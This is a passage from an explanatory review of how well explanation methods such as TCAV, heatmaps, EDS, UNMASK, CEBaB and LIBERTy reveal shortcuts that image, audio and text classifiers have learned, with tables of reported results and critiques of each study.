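They tested one concept method, TCAV, which measures how the score changes along a concept's vector. The concepts were six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect, plus the planted cues. When the researchers tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected the tag and a striped pattern but had difficulty with a blurred background. With only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal classifiers, so someone who hadn't thought to test for a tag would have had no warning. A test on so few concepts could also miss a real difference.

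They also concluded that TCAV gives fewer false alarms than heatmaps. This conclusion is less certain because their reported test result for false alarms is hard to reconcile with how they define that measure.

In a user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

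| What participants saw | Normal, not told | Spurious, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the spurious classifier only when they had TCAV and had been warned about the possible signals. However, TCAV users rated the spurious classifier one point below the normal one with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which took the spurious classifier below the middle of the scale. So the explanations may have helped unwarned users a little, but not enough for them to reject the classifier.

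### Can a machine read what people can't?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures are hard to interpret. To show this, they made artificial heatmaps for a classifier with a planted stripe. On the known-signal measure, random noise scored 0.965, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

The proposed Explainer Divergence Score uses a second classifier, here called the guesser, trained to predict from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is the guesser's accuracy on models not used in its training, so 0.5 means the explanations didn't help. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 and the random ones 0.512.

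The main experiments used two sets of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three planted cues: a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the guesser on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30. The concept method was CME, which some of the same researchers had developed. The table gives the range of scores across the three cues.

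| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts (CME) | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |

All three kinds of explanation carried some information about the shortcut, and concepts carried the least in five of the six comparisons. On 3dshapes, the guesser could identify a spurious model almost perfectly from heatmaps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it had been planted in. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could have used.

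This result is compatible with the user study. The guesser had learned from 70 models with the same planted cue, while a person checking a single classifier has no such examples. The guesser can also score well as long as the explanations differ consistently. If CME reported "heart" slightly more often for models that relied on a stripe, the guesser could use that difference, but a reader would learn nothing about the stripe.

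### Naming a planted sound

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) check the wording of the explanation itself. Their system derives concepts from the recordings instead of using a fixed list. It masks short pieces of a recording to find the ones that affect the classifier's output, and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. The system keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

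The researchers planted cues by selecting real recordings in which sounds occur together, such as applause and laughter. Their Concept Alignment Score is 1 if the final concepts include the expected answer and 0 otherwise. The expected answer is the planted sound if the classifier learned to rely on it, and otherwise the sound of the class itself. They count a shortcut as learned if the classifier does significantly better on clips with the planted sound than on clips without it. In the table, recall is the average of the recall for the class and the recall for all other classes combined.

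| Class and planted sound | Recall with planted sound | Recall without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

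Four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut, and the system named it in three cases. For the wind it gave only "continuous sound", which counts as a failure, although someone could listen to the clips and work out the rest. It correctly left the clock out for the classifier that hadn't learned to use it, so the total was 4 out of 5. It got 5 out of 5 for classifiers trained without the planted sounds. (The score is lenient. The concepts for ordinary applause included "beep" and "explosion", but they passed because "applause" was there too.)

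A bigger concern is that the researchers seem to have explained each classifier on the kind of clips it was trained on. If so, laughter was audible in the clips for one applause classifier and absent from those for the other, and a system that only described recordings could have produced the same difference. The clock is some evidence against this, because it was in the clips but not in the concepts, but the audio-language models could have failed to detect a quiet clock. Running both applause classifiers on the same clips with laughter would be a better test.

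### Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for shortcuts that text classifiers learned from ordinary training data. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and the system measures the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

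$$\Delta p = p(y\mid x')-p(y\mid x),$$

where $x'$ is the rewritten version of text $x$. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability by a statistically significant amount of more than 0.03 on average.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had established some of the shortcuts that two common language models, BERT and RoBERTa, learn from this task, so UNMASK's results could be partly checked. UNMASK rediscovered the main shortcuts, which are negation and words shared by both sentences. Of its ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, but the test did not show that either model used it.

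As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the system on film reviews. It found 13 word patterns common enough to test, and none passed. They expected this because a sentiment classifier is meant to use words like "great". Removing these particular patterns made little difference, but this doesn't show that the classifier ignores sentiment words. The rewritten review had to keep its sentiment, so the classifier may have used the original words and then responded the same way to their replacements.

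### Pairs of inputs that differ in one concept

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of edited restaurant reviews for testing explanations. Paid online workers edited 2,299 reviews, changing what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. For example, "excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster". The collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers checked each text, and the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal in 99% of cases.

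For a classifier with output $f$, the actual effect of an edit from $x$ to $x'$ is $f(x')-f(x)$. If an explanation method $E$ predicts an effect of $E(x,x')$, its error over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x')} d\big(f(x')-f(x),\,E(x,x')\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The toy birds show what this adds. Removing the crown from a bird with both marks against open sky lowers the probability of "cardinal" by 0.61 in classifier A and 0.11 in classifier B. An explanation that predicts a drop of 0.61 for both has no error on A and an error of 0.50 on B, even though its description of the bird is equally good.

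Abraham and colleagues compared several methods with a simple baseline. To predict how the classifier's output changes when the food gets worse, the baseline finds another review with bad food and the same ratings for everything else, and runs the classifier on it. This baseline beat nearly all the other methods, including TCAV. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, because its input doesn't specify whether the food is going from bad to good or from bad to unmentioned. But a person who reads "because of the food" would want to predict this kind of change.

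Human edits are also imperfect. Some workers rewrote large parts of a review, which may have changed its length or tone as well as what it said about the food. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the texts instead. They specify which concepts influence which others, choose a value for each, and have GPT-4o use the values to write a text, such as a job applicant's personal statement. To make a pair, they change one concept, recalculate the ones that depend on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and fictional author.

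They also measure order-faithfulness, which is how often an explanation ranks two changes in the same order as their actual effects. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method again matched similar texts, this time using a model trained on the same task. It scored 0.74, with an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Having a language model edit the text scored only 0.49, with an error of 0.55. Earlier research on CEBaB had found that editing works better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because CEBaB contains human edits, which language models imitate well.

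In their pairs, however, changing an applicant's gender can also change other concepts, because gender in the job data affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A classifier that ignored gender and used work experience would then appear to respond to gender whenever the edit changed both. The bank example has the same ambiguity. Edits that keep the other concepts fixed are a better standard for a head that reports concept contributions.

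*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 realistic generated images of CUB bird species, each with one attribute changed. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model reported a blue crown, along with every other concept usually listed for blue jays. This is direct evidence that a model trained on CUB attributes can recognise the species and output its usual concepts, as Rountree and colleagues' results had suggested. The known answer is what the image shows, so SUB tests concept scores rather than the reasons for a classification. But an engineer could run a fixed classifier on these images and check whether its score for "blue jay" falls when the crown is yellow.

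### Are planted shortcuts realistic?

Most planted cues are strong and easy to separate from the object, but real classifiers often combine a shortcut with legitimate evidence. Canizales and colleagues found that a significant share of the minimal explanations for the networks they studied mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. This finding depends on the concept vectors being named correctly, but it fits the earlier evidence that networks use both objects and backgrounds.

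The spurious score can miss such a mixture. Suppose the crown and the cheek patch always occur together. Adding foliage to a bird with neither mark raises classifier A's score from −2.5 to −0.5, which isn't enough to change the label to "cardinal". A's spurious score for foliage is therefore 0, so A would count as a normal classifier, and an explanation that correctly mentioned foliage would count as a false alarm. Recording the change in the classifier's score, as CEBaB does, would avoid this mistake.

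The kind of shortcut also matters. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast over the whole image, then tried to train classifiers to ignore these shortcuts. Penalising heatmaps for highlighting areas outside the clothes improved the explanations much more than the classifiers. It moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heatmap onto the clothes on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the label. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but it helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothes.

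Entangled cues are also harder to name, because the concept scores are less accurate. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) simulated an explanation with one true concept among many spurious ones. The score for the true concept had an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With at least 15 spurious concepts that tended to appear alongside it, the true concept usually didn't rank first, and its mean reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/3 for third) was at most 0.3. A method that reliably finds a hospital tag could therefore fail on a shortcut such as foliage, which tends to occur with branches, shade and certain species.

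### When the cue isn't in the vocabulary

As with foliage in the toy example, a head with a fixed list of concepts can't name a shortcut that isn't on the list, and may attribute its effect to a listed concept instead. Researchers can add likely shortcuts to the list. For its user study, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) put possibly spurious concepts into the vocabulary of a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, and participants marked the ones that seemed irrelevant. This can expose a shortcut that someone thought to include, such as snow behind wolves, but not one that nobody expected.

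Open vocabularies have limits too, as the audio system's "continuous sound" shows. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short line of code can detect, which rules out most differences of topic or style. When it found nothing in one set of texts, Ravuru and Srivastava couldn't tell whether the texts contained no shortcuts or only ones that their patterns couldn't express.

An engineer can test for this weakness by planting a cue and running the test twice, once with the cue in the vocabulary and once without. In the second run the head can't name the cue, but its output is still useful if it shows that the available concepts account for only part of the score. For classifier A and a bird in foliage with both marks, a head without a foliage concept should leave 2 of the 5.5 positive points unexplained. If it attributes all 5.5 to the crown and the cheek patch, its explanations of other images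 could also attribute a shortcut's contribution to other concepts.
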